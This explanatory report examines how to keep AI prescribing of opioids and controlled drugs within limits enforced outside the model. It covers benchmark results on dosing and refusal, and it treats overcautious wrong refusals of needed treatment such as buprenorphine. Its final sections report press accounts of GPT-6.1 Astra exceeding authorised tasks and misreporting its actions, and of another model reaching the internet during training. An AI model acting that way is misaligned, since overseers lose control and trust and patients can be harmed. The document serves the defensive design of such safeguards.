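# Keeping AI prescribing within hard limits: opioid and controlled-drug doses enforced outside the model

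## Opioid doses, controlled drugs and the actions an AI could take

AI prescribing means using an AI model to do work that doctors, pharmacists and nurses have so far done themselves, such as renewing a prescription, ordering a drug, releasing it from a pharmacy or infusing it into a vein. Utah has authorised pilots of AI prescription renewal, the first in any US state. The risks are greatest with opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl, and with other controlled substances, whose supply the law restricts because people may misuse them. A single wrong opioid order can kill a patient, and so can a long series of orders that each look ordinary.

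One safeguard is an external limit, which is a restriction on drug actions that something other than the AI model enforces and that the model cannot change or skip. Pharmacy software, an infusion pump, a statute or a pharmacist could each provide one. Most of these limits require a number, which is hard to choose for opioids because of their pharmacology.

### How opioids kill, and why the fatal dose varies

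Opioids kill mainly by slowing breathing until it stops. The breathing rhythm begins in the preBötzinger complex, a small cluster of brainstem neurons that carry μ-opioid receptors, the same type through which opioids relieve pain. *Neurobiological Pathways Underlying Opioid Addiction and Overdose* (2026) describes how activating these receptors opens potassium channels and shuts down calcium channels, so the neurons that drive each breath lose their excitation. Opioids also blunt the feedback that normally makes a person breathe harder as carbon dioxide builds up. In *Opioids depress breathing through two small brainstem sites*, Bachmutsky, Wei and colleagues (2020) removed the receptor from chosen sites in mice and found that the preBötzinger complex was the critical one.

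*Pain relief but respiratory depression* (Zoccal, 2026) describes how breathing under opioids becomes slow, irregular and shallow, and can progress to long pauses. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Opioid overdose* (2025) lists pinpoint pupils, unconsciousness and difficulty breathing as the signs of an overdose, and puts deaths from opioid overdose at about 125,000 worldwide in 2019. The drug naloxone reverses the effect if someone gives it in time, so in practice another person has to be there.

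Repeated opioid use produces tolerance, so the patient needs a higher dose for the same relief. *Endogenous opioid systems alterations in pain and opioid use disorder* reports that tolerance develops faster for pain relief and euphoria than for slowed breathing. A patient whose dose is raised to maintain pain relief therefore also moves closer to the dose that stops breathing.

Tolerance also fades when a person stops taking opioids. People who die of heroin overdoses often have less of the drug in their bodies than a highly tolerant user would be expected to survive. *Ethanol Reversal of Tolerance to the Respiratory Depressant Effects of Morphine* reports the usual interpretation, that the victims took their normal dose after time in prison or detoxification had lowered their tolerance. WHO notes that people leaving prison have very high overdose rates in the first four weeks. A system that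 renews last year's prescription after a gap of some months may therefore be giving the patient a far more dangerous dose, even though the amount is unchanged.

Drug labels set limits based on a patient's opioid tolerance. The OxyContin (extended-release oxycodone) label on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) site reserves the 60 mg and 80 mg tablets, any single dose above 40 mg and any daily total above 80 mg for patients with established tolerance. An older label for the Duragesic fentanyl patch, also on the FDA site, rules out the patch for patients without tolerance because it could cause life-threatening inadequate breathing.

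Patients can tolerate very different opioid doses. *A report of three cancer patients on opioid analgesia receiving spinal anesthesia* covers one patient on 20 mg of oral oxycodone and another on 2 g of intravenous morphine. Neither suffered respiratory depression, even when a spinal anaesthetic suddenly removed their pain, which stimulates breathing. According to the report, clinicians have no clinical method for measuring tolerance. A doctor or software has to infer it from the patient's history, and a dispensing record shows what the patient collected, which may not be what they took.

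### Morphine milligram equivalents

Opioids differ greatly in strength per milligram, so clinicians and regulators compare them on a common scale, morphine milligram equivalents (MME). Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022), in *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain*, give the conversion factors that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses. Morphine has a factor of 1, codeine 0.15, oxycodone 1.5 and hydromorphone 5. To get the daily MME, multiply the total daily dose in milligrams by the factor. For extended-release oxycodone, which patients take once every 12 hours:

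- 10 mg × 2 = 20 mg a day, and 20 × 1.5 = 30 MME a day
- 30 mg × 2 = 60 mg a day, and 60 × 1.5 = 90 MME a day

The guideline puts the lowest starting dosage for a patient new to opioids at roughly 20 to 30 MME a day and advises clinicians to pause and reassess before going to 50 or above. It also recommends starting with immediate-release tablets and considering extended-release opioids only for patients who have already taken, for example, 30 mg of oral oxycodone a day for at least a week. A filter that checked only MME would pass an extended-release prescription of 10 mg every 12 hours for a patient new to opioids, because the dose is within the starting range, even though the guideline advises against it.

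The MME scale is rough. The fentanyl patch label, as revised in December 2025 and reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Fentanyl (fentanyl)* (2026), counts a patient as tolerant after a week on any of several daily doses, among them 60 mg of morphine, 30 mg of oral oxycodone, 8 mg of oral hydromorphone or 25 mg of oral oxymorphone. The CDC factors convert these doses to 60, 45, 40 and 75 MME respectively. A rule that defined "tolerant" as "60 MME or more" would therefore exclude some patients on oxycodone or hydromorphone whom the label counts as tolerant, and include some on oxymorphone whose dose is below the label's threshold.

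Using the wrong units can also produce a wrong MME total. The conversion factor for fentanyl patches, 2.4, applies to micrograms per hour, so a 25-microgram-per-hour patch counts as 60 MME a day. Software that applied the factor to the patch's daily dose of 0.6 mg would record about 1.4 MME. Dowell and colleagues also warn against using MME to switch a patient from one opioid to another. The new drug usually has to start at a substantially lower dose than the calculation gives, because tolerance to one opioid carries over only partly to the next.

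Even if every dose were converted perfectly to morphine milligram equivalents (MME), no dose would be free of overdose risk, and the risk rises with the dose. In the observational studies that Dowell and colleagues reviewed, patients on 50 to under 100 MME a day had 1.9 to 4.6 times the overdose risk of patients on less than 20, and those on 100 or more had 2.0 to 8.9 times the risk. Among veterans with chronic pain and an opioid prescription, those who died of an opioid overdose had a median prescribed dose of 60 MME a day, compared with 25 for the others. A cap of 90 MME would therefore have allowed the prescriptions of at least half of those who died.

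These are associations, and the absolute risks are less certain than the ratios. FDA (2025) reported in a safety communication on long-term opioid use that 1.5 to 4% of new long-term users overdosed within five years, and that about 17% of first overdoses were fatal. But the researchers lost track of roughly 80% of the patients, and the entry rules may have selected people at lower risk.

A cap can also be too low. Dowell and colleagues say their recommendations are not meant as "absolute limits for policy or practice". They report that rigid use of the CDC's earlier thresholds, along with abrupt tapers, contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour. A fixed limit on an AI prescriber could therefore plausibly be based on the patient's record of recent doses, formulations and sedatives, or be set for patients without tolerance, with every higher dose referred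 to a human. With the second approach, patients who already take high doses depend on how quickly that human responds.

### From recommendation to administration

A drug goes through several steps before it reaches the patient. An AI could in principle act at any of them, and its mistakes matter more when fewer checks remain.

| Step | What an AI could do | Who or what stands after it |
|---|---|---|
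| Recommend | Suggest a drug and dose to a clinician, or answer a patient's question | The clinician who decides whether to order; nobody, if the patient already has the tablets at home |
| Order | Enter the drug, strength, directions and quantity | The person who signs, and any dose check in the ordering software |
| Sign | Authorise the order, where law and access rights permit | The pharmacist, the pharmacy's software and the insurer |
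| Verify | Check the order for interactions, allergies and dose, and clear it | The person or machine that fills it |
| Dispense | Direct a cabinet or robot to release the drug | A nurse in hospital; the patient or a caregiver at home |
| Administer | Start an infusion or change its rate | The pump's own limits, staff who watch the patient's breathing, and naloxone |

According to the *Patient Safety Primer*, the pharmacist checks for interactions and allergies, then releases the right quantity of the drug. A nurse usually gives it in hospital, while patients and caregivers do so at home. The pharmacist is therefore often the last professional to check a home patient's dose. Some hospital patients use a patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump, which gives a preset opioid dose when the patient presses a button and enforces a minimum time between doses, called the lockout interval.

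People make errors all along this chain. AHRQ's *Reducing and Preventing Adverse Drug Events To Decrease Hospital Costs* tabulates hospital studies from 1995 in which 39 to 49% of medication errors occurred at ordering, 26 to 38% at administration, and 11 to 14% each at transcription and dispensing, with transcription at the lower end. The figures show how much the later steps have to catch, but they are old and describe human error, so they don't predict where an AI would go wrong.

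The table assumes that the AI acts at one step and somebody else handles the next. A hospital or pharmacy could break that assumption and barely notice. For example, if one model drafts an order and a second copy of the model verifies it, both may read the same faulty record and misjudge the patient's tolerance in the same way. The pharmacy has then lost a check that still appears in the workflow diagram. Signing needs particular care because it turns a draft into an instruction that other people act on. Federal and state law also restrict who may sign for a controlled drug.

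### Four ways for supply to run without a bound

"Unbounded" prescribing can mean any of four things, and a limit on one does little for the others.

Dose size is the obvious case. Knoa Pharma's product data (2026) list OxyContin tablets from 10 mg to 80 mg. An AI that picked the 80 mg tablet instead of the 10 mg, with the same instruction to take one every 12 hours, would raise the daily dose from 30 to 240 MME. A cap on the single or daily dose would block that order.

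The same cap does not limit the quantity per order. At 10 mg every 12 hours, a 30-day supply is 60 tablets, or 900 MME. An order for 600 tablets has the same daily dose of 30 MME but puts 9,000 MME in the patient's home, where the patient may take too many tablets, a child may find them or a relative may sell them. Preventing this requires a limit on tablets or on days of supply.

Orders that are too frequent can get round both caps. If the system issues the correct 60-tablet order every 10 days instead of every 30, each order passes, but the patient accumulates enough oxycodone for 90 MME a day. Preventing this requires a cumulative limit, which caps the total drug supplied to one person over a period across all orders. The software that enforces the limit needs a record of earlier supply and, where several prescribers are involved, outside data. US states keep such data in prescription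 drug monitoring programs (PDMPs), databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each patient. Dowell and colleagues advise clinicians to check these databases when they start opioid treatment and periodically afterwards.

That leaves the number of patients or accounts. A cumulative limit applies per person, but someone with five accounts gets five allowances unless the accounts are linked to one identity. Even when every patient is real, an AI that misread one kind of record could issue thousands of slightly excessive renewals, each within its patient's limit, before anyone compared them. A doctor can see only so many people in a day, which limits the damage from a bad habit, but software has no such ceiling. Only a cap on the system's total output, or a pause after some number of orders, addresses this problem.

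### Hard limits, soft limits and refusal

The terms used for infusion pump limits also work for prescribing. Hospital staff load a pump with a drug library that sets high and low values for dose, rate and concentration. In *TJC offers tips to boost smart infusion pump safety*, Michelle Mandrack of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US charity that studies drug errors, explains that a hard stop means the infusion "cannot go forward as entered", while a user can override a soft stop. In prescribing, a hard limit blocks the action and gives the requester no permitted way to override it, while a soft limit is a warning that the requester may dismiss.

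People dismiss warnings for bad reasons. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* gives the example of an infusion pump's low-concentration alert. If a nurse programs a concentration lower than the one actually in the bag, the pump delivers too much fluid and the patient gets an overdose. A nurse who takes "low" to mean "safe" may override a soft alert, whereas a hard stop forces her to reprogram the pump. A soft limit is even weaker when an AI makes the request. A warning at least makes a person think for a moment, but an AI allowed to override it may do so every time, unless the designers send the warning to a human.

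A hard limit blocks an order only "as entered", so the requester can still enter a different one. A system that limits each order but not the total could block one order for 100 mg and pass two for 50 mg each. The check also has to be running. Mandrack, in ECRI's *ISMP issues revised and expanded guidelines*, lists failure to engage the dose-checking system among the frequent causes of pump errors. In AI prescribing, an enforcement layer would do this check. This is software between the model and the prescribing or dispensing system that examines each proposed action and allows or blocks it. It can enforce limits only if the model has no other route to the pharmacy.

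Unlike a hard limit, a refusal comes from the model itself, which declines a request because of its training or instructions. A refusal can respond to details that a numerical cap would miss. For example, if a patient mentions in passing that he stopped his tablets two months ago, the model has good reason not to renew the old dose. But a refusal depends on the model's judgement, which a false claim from the patient or a clever prompt can change. Neither can change a hard limit outside the model, unless the limit uses the same false claim as an input.

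The simplest hard limit removes whole classes of drug from the formulary, the list of drugs that a system permits, without setting any doses. US law supplies ready-made classes. *Drug Scheduling*, from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), sets out five schedules. Schedule I holds drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, which nobody may prescribe. Schedule II covers medicines with a high potential for abuse, including oxycodone, fentanyl, methadone and the stimulant Adderall. The potential for abuse then falls through Schedule III (ketamine, testosterone) and Schedule IV (the sedatives Xanax and Valium) to Schedule V, which includes some codeine cough preparations. The schedules rank drugs by medical use and by the risk of abuse and dependence, and a drug's schedule is a poor guide to how much of it would stop a person's breathing. Tramadol, an opioid, is in Schedule IV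 with Xanax and Valium. Those two are benzodiazepines, which WHO names among the drugs that raise the risk of overdose when combined with opioids. A system that blocked only Schedule II could still prescribe all three.

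## Tests of language models on dosing and refusal

A model's refusal could serve as a dose limit if the model reliably recognised dangerous requests. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested parts of that ability on written cases and simulated health records. They measured how often models approved a dose that the label prohibits and how much opioid the models would prescribe for a patient to take home after surgery, and checked whether the models could place a correct order.

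### Questions with a known dose limit

Painkillers sold without a prescription make a simple test because the label gives the largest single dose, the shortest interval between doses and the maximum for 24 hours. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoseBench, 230 questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit posts. Two annotators compared each question with the drug labels. They judged the dose permitted in 74 questions and prohibited in 114, while the other 42 lacked a necessary fact or needed clinical judgement. Eight models answered every question five times, and the researchers scored each model's most common answer.

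The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 49.6%. The models wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. It checked the total against the 4,000 mg daily maximum but missed that each dose was double the 1,000 mg single-dose limit.

The researchers also tested a prompt with a checklist that reminded the model to check strength, earlier doses, elapsed time, the 24-hour total and missing facts. The table gives results for five of the eight models.

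| Model | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Unanswerable questions recognised | Accuracy with checklist | Prohibited doses approved with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% | 42.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% | 56.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% | 50.9% | 10.5% |
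| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 49.1% | 59.6% |

GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses as Qwen2.5-14B, although their accuracy was almost the same. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model in the test, approved few prohibited doses, but it gave a clear "no" to only 48.2% of all prohibited doses. For most of the rest, it replied that it lacked the information to decide.

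The models' failures are only partly explained by ignorance of the limits. Adding the label facts to the prompt made all eight models more accurate, by a median of 3.7 percentage points. However, the median rate of wrong approvals did not change, and six of the eight models became worse at noticing that a question was missing information.

These rates don't transfer directly to opioid prescribing. A prescribing system usually receives the drug, strength and quantity in separate fields, which are easier to work with than a Reddit post. But safe opioid doses, unlike safe paracetamol doses, depend on the patient's tolerance, which the model has to infer from their history.

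### Opioid supplies after surgery

In *Beyond Binary Audits*, Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026) tested language models on opioid prescribing decisions. They took ten short cases of pain after surgery from Q-PAIN, a 2021 collection for detecting bias in pain treatment, and varied the patient's name, race and gender to make 80 versions. Each model had to say whether it would prescribe an opioid and, if so, whether the supply should be low (one week) or high (four weeks). A clinical expert had marked one week as correct in every case. They then added two options, "medium (2 weeks)" and "none of the above", without changing the patient's details.

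The new options alone changed many answers. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, chose the one-week supply in 86% of cases when it had two options and in 59% when it had four. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 100% to 67.5%, and the average drop across the four models was 21 percentage points. One patient needs a dose of hydrocodone every six hours, so a one-week supply is 28 doses and a two-week supply is 56. A cap on daily MME would not prevent the larger supply, because the daily dose is the same.

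A hospital might try to make the model's answers more consistent by giving it guidelines. Roy and colleagues had software search 77 guideline documents on pain and surgical care and insert the ten closest matching passages into the prompt. With these passages, GPT-5.4 chose one week in all 80 cases, even with four options. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 also improved, but their scores still fell by about 40 and 26 points, respectively, when the extra options were added.

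The test has only ten cases, and the researchers ran each prompt once. One week was always the right answer, so a model that picked the smallest supply without reading the case would have scored 100%. An opioid was appropriate in every case, so the results cannot show whether a model would refuse one when it should.

Demographic bias was much smaller than the effect of the answer options. In the original 2021 work, GPT-3's probability of denying treatment was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men. The four newer models agreed to prescribe in nearly every case, so there were hardly any refusals to compare. When the extra options were available, GPT-4.1-mini switched to a larger supply for 40% of White patients and 30% of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, a difference that chance could easily produce in 80 cases. After the researchers added details such as psychiatric history and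 opioid tolerance, only Llama 3.1 without guidelines showed statistically significant differences between groups, and these were small.

Models can differ widely in how often they recommend strong opioids. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested four publicly downloadable models on the same cases. Gemma3 recommended a strong opioid in 28% of its responses and ministral-3 in 51%. A clinic that switched from Gemma3 to ministral-3 could nearly double its strong-opioid recommendations without intending to.

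### Specialist advice and real orders

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) created the benchmark *First, do NOHARM*, which they have since extended, to measure the potential harm of a model's advice, because real consultations have more than one acceptable answer. They adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and added ten variants of each. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, counting the harm of both taking a wrong action and leaving out a necessary one. In their example of a simple urinary infection, prescribing an opioid for the pain counts as inappropriate.

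The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. Wu and colleagues caution that these figures come from a scoring rubric and are not rates of injury to patients. The benchmark measures dosing only coarsely, since a response that names the right drug with a different dose or duration still gets half credit. Its ten specialties do not include pain or addiction medicine.

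Other researchers have let models place orders. *MedAgentBench* (2025) gave 12 models 300 tasks in a simulated record system with 100 patient profiles. It concluded that the models, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were not ready to work as highly reliable agents. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite that includes the benchmark's second version, describes tasks such as adjusting a potassium dose, which the model must finish within eight rounds. *RxSafeBench* (2025), which tests medication safety in simulated consultations, also concludes that current models fall short of the demands of clinical use.

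Most MedAgentBench tasks need only one step. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) set 100 longer tasks, which took 27 actions on average. The model had to search a patient's record, decide on treatment, create the orders and write the notes. Scripts then checked which orders existed in the record. Of 12 models, GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks (46.3%), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (31.7%). On the 26 prescribing tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 41.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28.2%. Across all 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 completed only 28% in all three of its runs.

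A model fails a PhysicianBench task if it misses any of several checkpoints, so a 54% failure rate does not mean that 54% of patients would come to harm. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion and more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Orders usually failed because the model described the right action in its note but never created the order.

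One run by Claude Opus 4.6 combined several of these errors. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol, partly because of opioid use. The model retrieved her records, mistook her condition for a different form of adrenal failure, and recommended fludrocortisone, which she did not need and which can raise blood pressure. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but did not order one. A dose cap would not have helped her, because the drug was wrong.

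Results change quickly as developers release new models. GPT-5.4 completed 27.7% of PhysicianBench tasks, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about a month later, completed 46.3%. But GPT-5.6-terra was less accurate on DoseBench than the older GPT-5.4-mini. DoseBench, PhysicianBench, NOHARM and the test by Roy and colleagues do not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released or announced in September 2026, so these models' error rates on the tasks are unknown.

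### Why refusal is a weak dose limit

A refusal is also the model's decision, so it is open to the same errors, and an honest patient can bypass it by accident.

Wording is one cause. Adding answer options to the surgery cases changed the supply that models chose, although the patients were the same. Similarly, every model's score fell when Wu and colleagues changed details that did not affect the right advice, such as an unrelated past illness. If a dose limit depends on how somebody describes the case, identical patients can end up with different limits.

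Whether a model refuses also depends on what the user tells it. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the prompt included the patient's own pain rating, and the model had to assess the severity itself. Qwen3 and llama3.2 returned the patient's number every time, gemma3 did so in 83.3% of responses and ministral-3 in 60.8%. The researchers removed the rating from the main study because a copied rating cannot show whether the model is biased. Doctors also rely on what patients say about their pain, and often have nothing better. But a dispensing record can confirm or contradict a patient's account of last year's dose, and a model that accepts that account unchecked has no firm basis for a limit.

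Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026), in *Medication counseling with large language models*, built a prototype to advise pharmacy customers on emergency contraceptive pills. They note that models tend to take what a user says at face value and that it is hard to make them ask follow-up questions. They partly addressed this by having a separate software tool return a result with an instruction about what to ask next.

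Refusal is especially unreliable for enforcing a cumulative limit. A model has no record of earlier sessions unless other software supplies it, so ten requests for a week's supply, spread over ten sessions, may each look reasonable. It also lacks other clinics' prescriptions unless someone connects it to the state's PDMP. Even with the full history in the prompt, the model would still have to add up the doses correctly, and DoseBench suggests that models often fail to apply a limit to earlier doses.

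Researchers have also defeated the safeguards of medical models in adversarial tests.

### Small error rates over many requests

Suppose that a model wrongly approves 0.1% of all requests. Over 100,000 requests, the expected number of wrong approvals is

0.001 × 100,000 = 100

If one person makes 100 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success and independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

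1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%

The expected total of 100 is correct whether or not the attempts are independent, but the 9.5% is correct only if they are. Models tend to repeat their answers. On DoseBench, GPT-5.6-terra's five answers to a question matched its most common answer 93.6% of the time on average, even though that answer was often wrong. If a model's errors all came from particular requests that it always misjudges, a refused request would be refused all 100 times it was repeated, while a misjudged request would succeed the first time.

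GPT-5.5's results on PhysicianBench show this clustering. If the model had an independent 46.3% chance of success on every run of every task, it would have completed about 84% of tasks at least once in three runs and 10% in all three. The actual figures were 57.4% and 28.0%, because it tended to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others.

But people don't usually repeat a refused request word for word. Someone who changes the story after each refusal may have a better chance than 9.5%, because the earlier refusals show what to leave out. A pharmacy that locks the account after three refusals would reduce the chance to well below 9.5%. Errors can also cluster across patients, so the 100 wrong approvals might all come within a few days of a faulty software update.

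An error rate also needs a clear denominator. If the model should refuse 1,000 of the 100,000 requests and wrongly approves 14% of those 1,000, the lowest rate in DoseBench's standard test, it makes 140 wrong approvals, or 0.14% of all requests. A company could then truthfully advertise an error rate of about one in 700, even though the model approves one in seven of the requests it should refuse.

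A model would have to handle about 3,000 independent prohibited requests without a wrong approval to show with 95% confidence that it wrongly approves fewer than 0.1% of such requests. GPT-5.4-mini with the checklist approved none of DoseBench's 114 prohibited doses, but a model with a true wrong-approval rate of 2.6% would also approve none of the 114 about one time in 20.

### Refusing treatment that patients need

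GPT-5.4-mini's clean record with the checklist also came with a drop in overall accuracy, from 62.2% to 30.9%, which is lower than it would have scored by approving everything. Of the 188 DoseBench questions with a definite yes or no answer, it got only about 31 right. It would usually have failed to tell a patient who could safely take another tablet that they could.

Wrong refusals matter more for people on long-term opioids, because a model that suddenly refuses a renewal could do the same harm as the abrupt tapers the CDC guideline warns about. In the surgery cases, the four models almost always agreed to treat the pain. But when Roy and colleagues reversed only the order of the guideline passages in GPT-5.4's prompt, the model failed to prescribe in 11 of 80 cases where prescribing was the correct answer.

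Doctors prescribe buprenorphine, an opioid and a controlled substance, to people with opioid addiction because it relieves withdrawal and craving. A legitimate request therefore mentions an opioid and a history of addiction, and may come from a patient who is anxious about missing a dose. A model that has learned to treat these details as warning signs could refuse the people the drug protects, and some of them might go back to heroin or illegal fentanyl.

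Neither NOHARM nor PhysicianBench reports how often models refuse to prescribe buprenorphine. PhysicianBench has only four tasks on managing substance use, far too few to estimate a refusal rate. A developer who made a model stricter about opioids could not use either benchmark to find out how many patients who need buprenorphine it would turn away. Measuring this would require matched cases in which the same drug is right for one patient and wrong for another.

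### The case for the model's judgement

Fixed rules also have weaknesses, particularly with ordinary language. Kousar and colleagues built a simple rule-based checker for DoseBench that searched each question for the drug, dose and time and compared them with the label. The language models could process all 230 questions, but the checker could process only 38, and it answered 34.2% of those correctly.

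Sabel and colleagues began their pharmacy project with a system that moved through predefined conversation states, but it was too rigid to be useful. Its table of reasons to avoid a pill lists "Severe Malabsorption Disorder", but a customer is more likely to mention coeliac disease. The later prototype uses a language model to connect the two, then looks up suitable pills in a fixed table. This division of work is sensible, though the researchers have not formally evaluated the prototype and recommend human supervision at first.

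The same ability could help with opioids. A patient may write that he has been "sleeping all day since the new tablets", which could be an early sign of overdose, but a check on milligrams alone would still pass the renewal. A model could detect the sign and send the request to a clinician. The rule-based checker's failures on DoseBench also came largely from difficulty reading free text. Once an order states the drug, strength and quantity in separate fields, ordinary software can easily compare the dose with a cap.

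Model advice can also improve a doctor's decisions. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher with access to AI, but they left out many of its good suggestions and still scored below the leading models working alone. In a separate experiment, having a different company's model review a model's advice improved the final score by 2.6 percentage points more than having the model review its own. That supports the concern about using two copies of one model to draft and verify an order, although the difference is modest.

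In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) have the model enforce an organisation's rules through its own reasoning. They put the rules in the model's prompt and require it to reason about them before each important action, then proceed, correct its plan or pass the decision to a human. They argue that an external rule covers only the situations its writer foresaw, whereas a model that understands the rule's purpose can apply it to new situations, as a good employee would.

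One test in a retail supply chain used four scenarios, each run ten times with different wording. The model made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs. Both errors followed ambiguous wording. In both, the model retrieved the correct rules and identified the conflict, but then reasoned to the wrong decision. With so few runs, the true error rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 17%.

One of the errors involved a numerical limit. The rules required human approval for any order above $10,000, and the model handled a $45,000 order correctly in nine runs out of ten. Ordinary software that compared the two numbers would have stopped the order every time, as it would an opioid dose above a cap. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a deterministic enforcement layer, which is code that always gives the same result for the same input, for applications that cannot tolerate such variation.

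## How a dose limit outside the model works, and what it guarantees

A deterministic enforcement layer splits prescribing between two programs. The AI model proposes an order, and ordinary code decides whether the order goes to the pharmacy. A renewal would run as follows:

1. The model reads the patient's request and record, then fills in a form with fixed fields for the patient, drug, strength, unit, route, directions and quantity.
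2. The code looks up the limits, the patient's identity and the earlier supply in databases that the model cannot change.
3. The code compares the order with each rule. If any check fails, it sends nothing to the pharmacy and passes the case to a human.
4. If every check passes, the code deducts the quantity from the patient's remaining allowance and sends the order with its own credentials.

The credentials are the keys or passwords that the pharmacy's system accepts, and only the code holds them. The model can write an order for a thousand tablets, but the order does not reach the pharmacy unless the code sends it.

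If the code and its data are correct, no output from the model can make the system send an order that breaks a rule, which is a stronger guarantee than a low error rate. It holds even if the model makes a mistake, a patient has deceived it, or it is a new model that nobody has tested on opioids.

The fixed form can affect the model's answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, tested models on 200 diagnostic cases from traditional Chinese medicine and found that even leading models sometimes broke the required format or never finished reasoning. A strict protocol for reasoning and output raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by about 0.27 but lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models by 0.087 to 0.120. The researchers traced the lower scores to the restricted answer format. A prescribing system might avoid some of this loss by letting the model reason in free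 text and applying the form only to the final order. If the form is incomplete, the code should reject it rather than guess the missing field.

### Three conditions from 1972

The idea of a small, separate checker comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write programs to take control of the operating system. An AI model inside a hospital's software is in a similar position to that user, because it needs real access to do its job.

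Anderson proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three conditions:

- It always runs.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed these conditions. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, and users' programs had to call the operating system for input and output. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the checker either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several teams had already broken into it.

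For prescribing, "always runs" means that every route to the drug passes through the code. In a hospital, these routes may include an electronic prescribing link, a telephone line, a renewal inbox and a dispensing cabinet. If the model can also use a web browser where a doctor is logged in, it can click "send" there and skip the checks.

Protection from tampering has to cover the limits, the drug table, the supply record and the system clock as well as the code. A model that could change the date of the last order could make an early renewal look due. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents for drug discovery that removes forbidden tools from an agent's list in code, instead of telling the agent not to use them. Mozi also has a "permissive" mode for debugging, which gives an agent every tool. A similar mode in a pharmacy system would suspend the dose limit,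 so the model must not be able to turn it on.

The code that compares a dose with a ceiling can be very short. But Anderson's rule is that any program that can run without the checks is part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions. By that reasoning, the software that matches patients to records and converts doses to MME also needs full testing, because an error there can defeat the ceiling. Anderson also warned that teams who try to break into a system can find flaws but cannot show that none remain. Some engineers therefore use mathematical proof, which they have applied to infusion pumps.

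### Why the model must not hold the keys

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said the balance was hard to find.

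These press accounts of a company's own tests don't give a failure rate, but they describe a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and a dose limit is an obstacle. If the limit is only an instruction in the prompt, or if the model holds a password that bypasses the checks, the limit depends on the behaviour that OpenAI found unreliable.

Monitoring the model is not enough either. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an earlier incident in which a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to have no internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A pharmacist who got such an alert might still hold back a packet of tablets, but an opioid infusion could have stopped the patient's breathing by then.

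### What the code checks

**Permitted drug.** The name "oxycodone" covers both immediate-release and extended-release tablets, so the code looks up the exact product on the formulary. It should reject any product not listed there, because checking against a list of forbidden drugs instead would let through a new product that nobody had added yet.

The code takes the patient's identity from the login or from the staff member who verified it, not from the name the model enters in the form. Otherwise the model could order drugs under another patient's name and use that person's allowance.

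Each product has one permitted unit and one permitted route. The code should reject any mismatch, such as milligrams for a drug dosed in micrograms, and leave the correction to a human. The same dose of morphine is much stronger injected into a vein than taken by mouth, so a dose limit is of little use unless the route is also specified.

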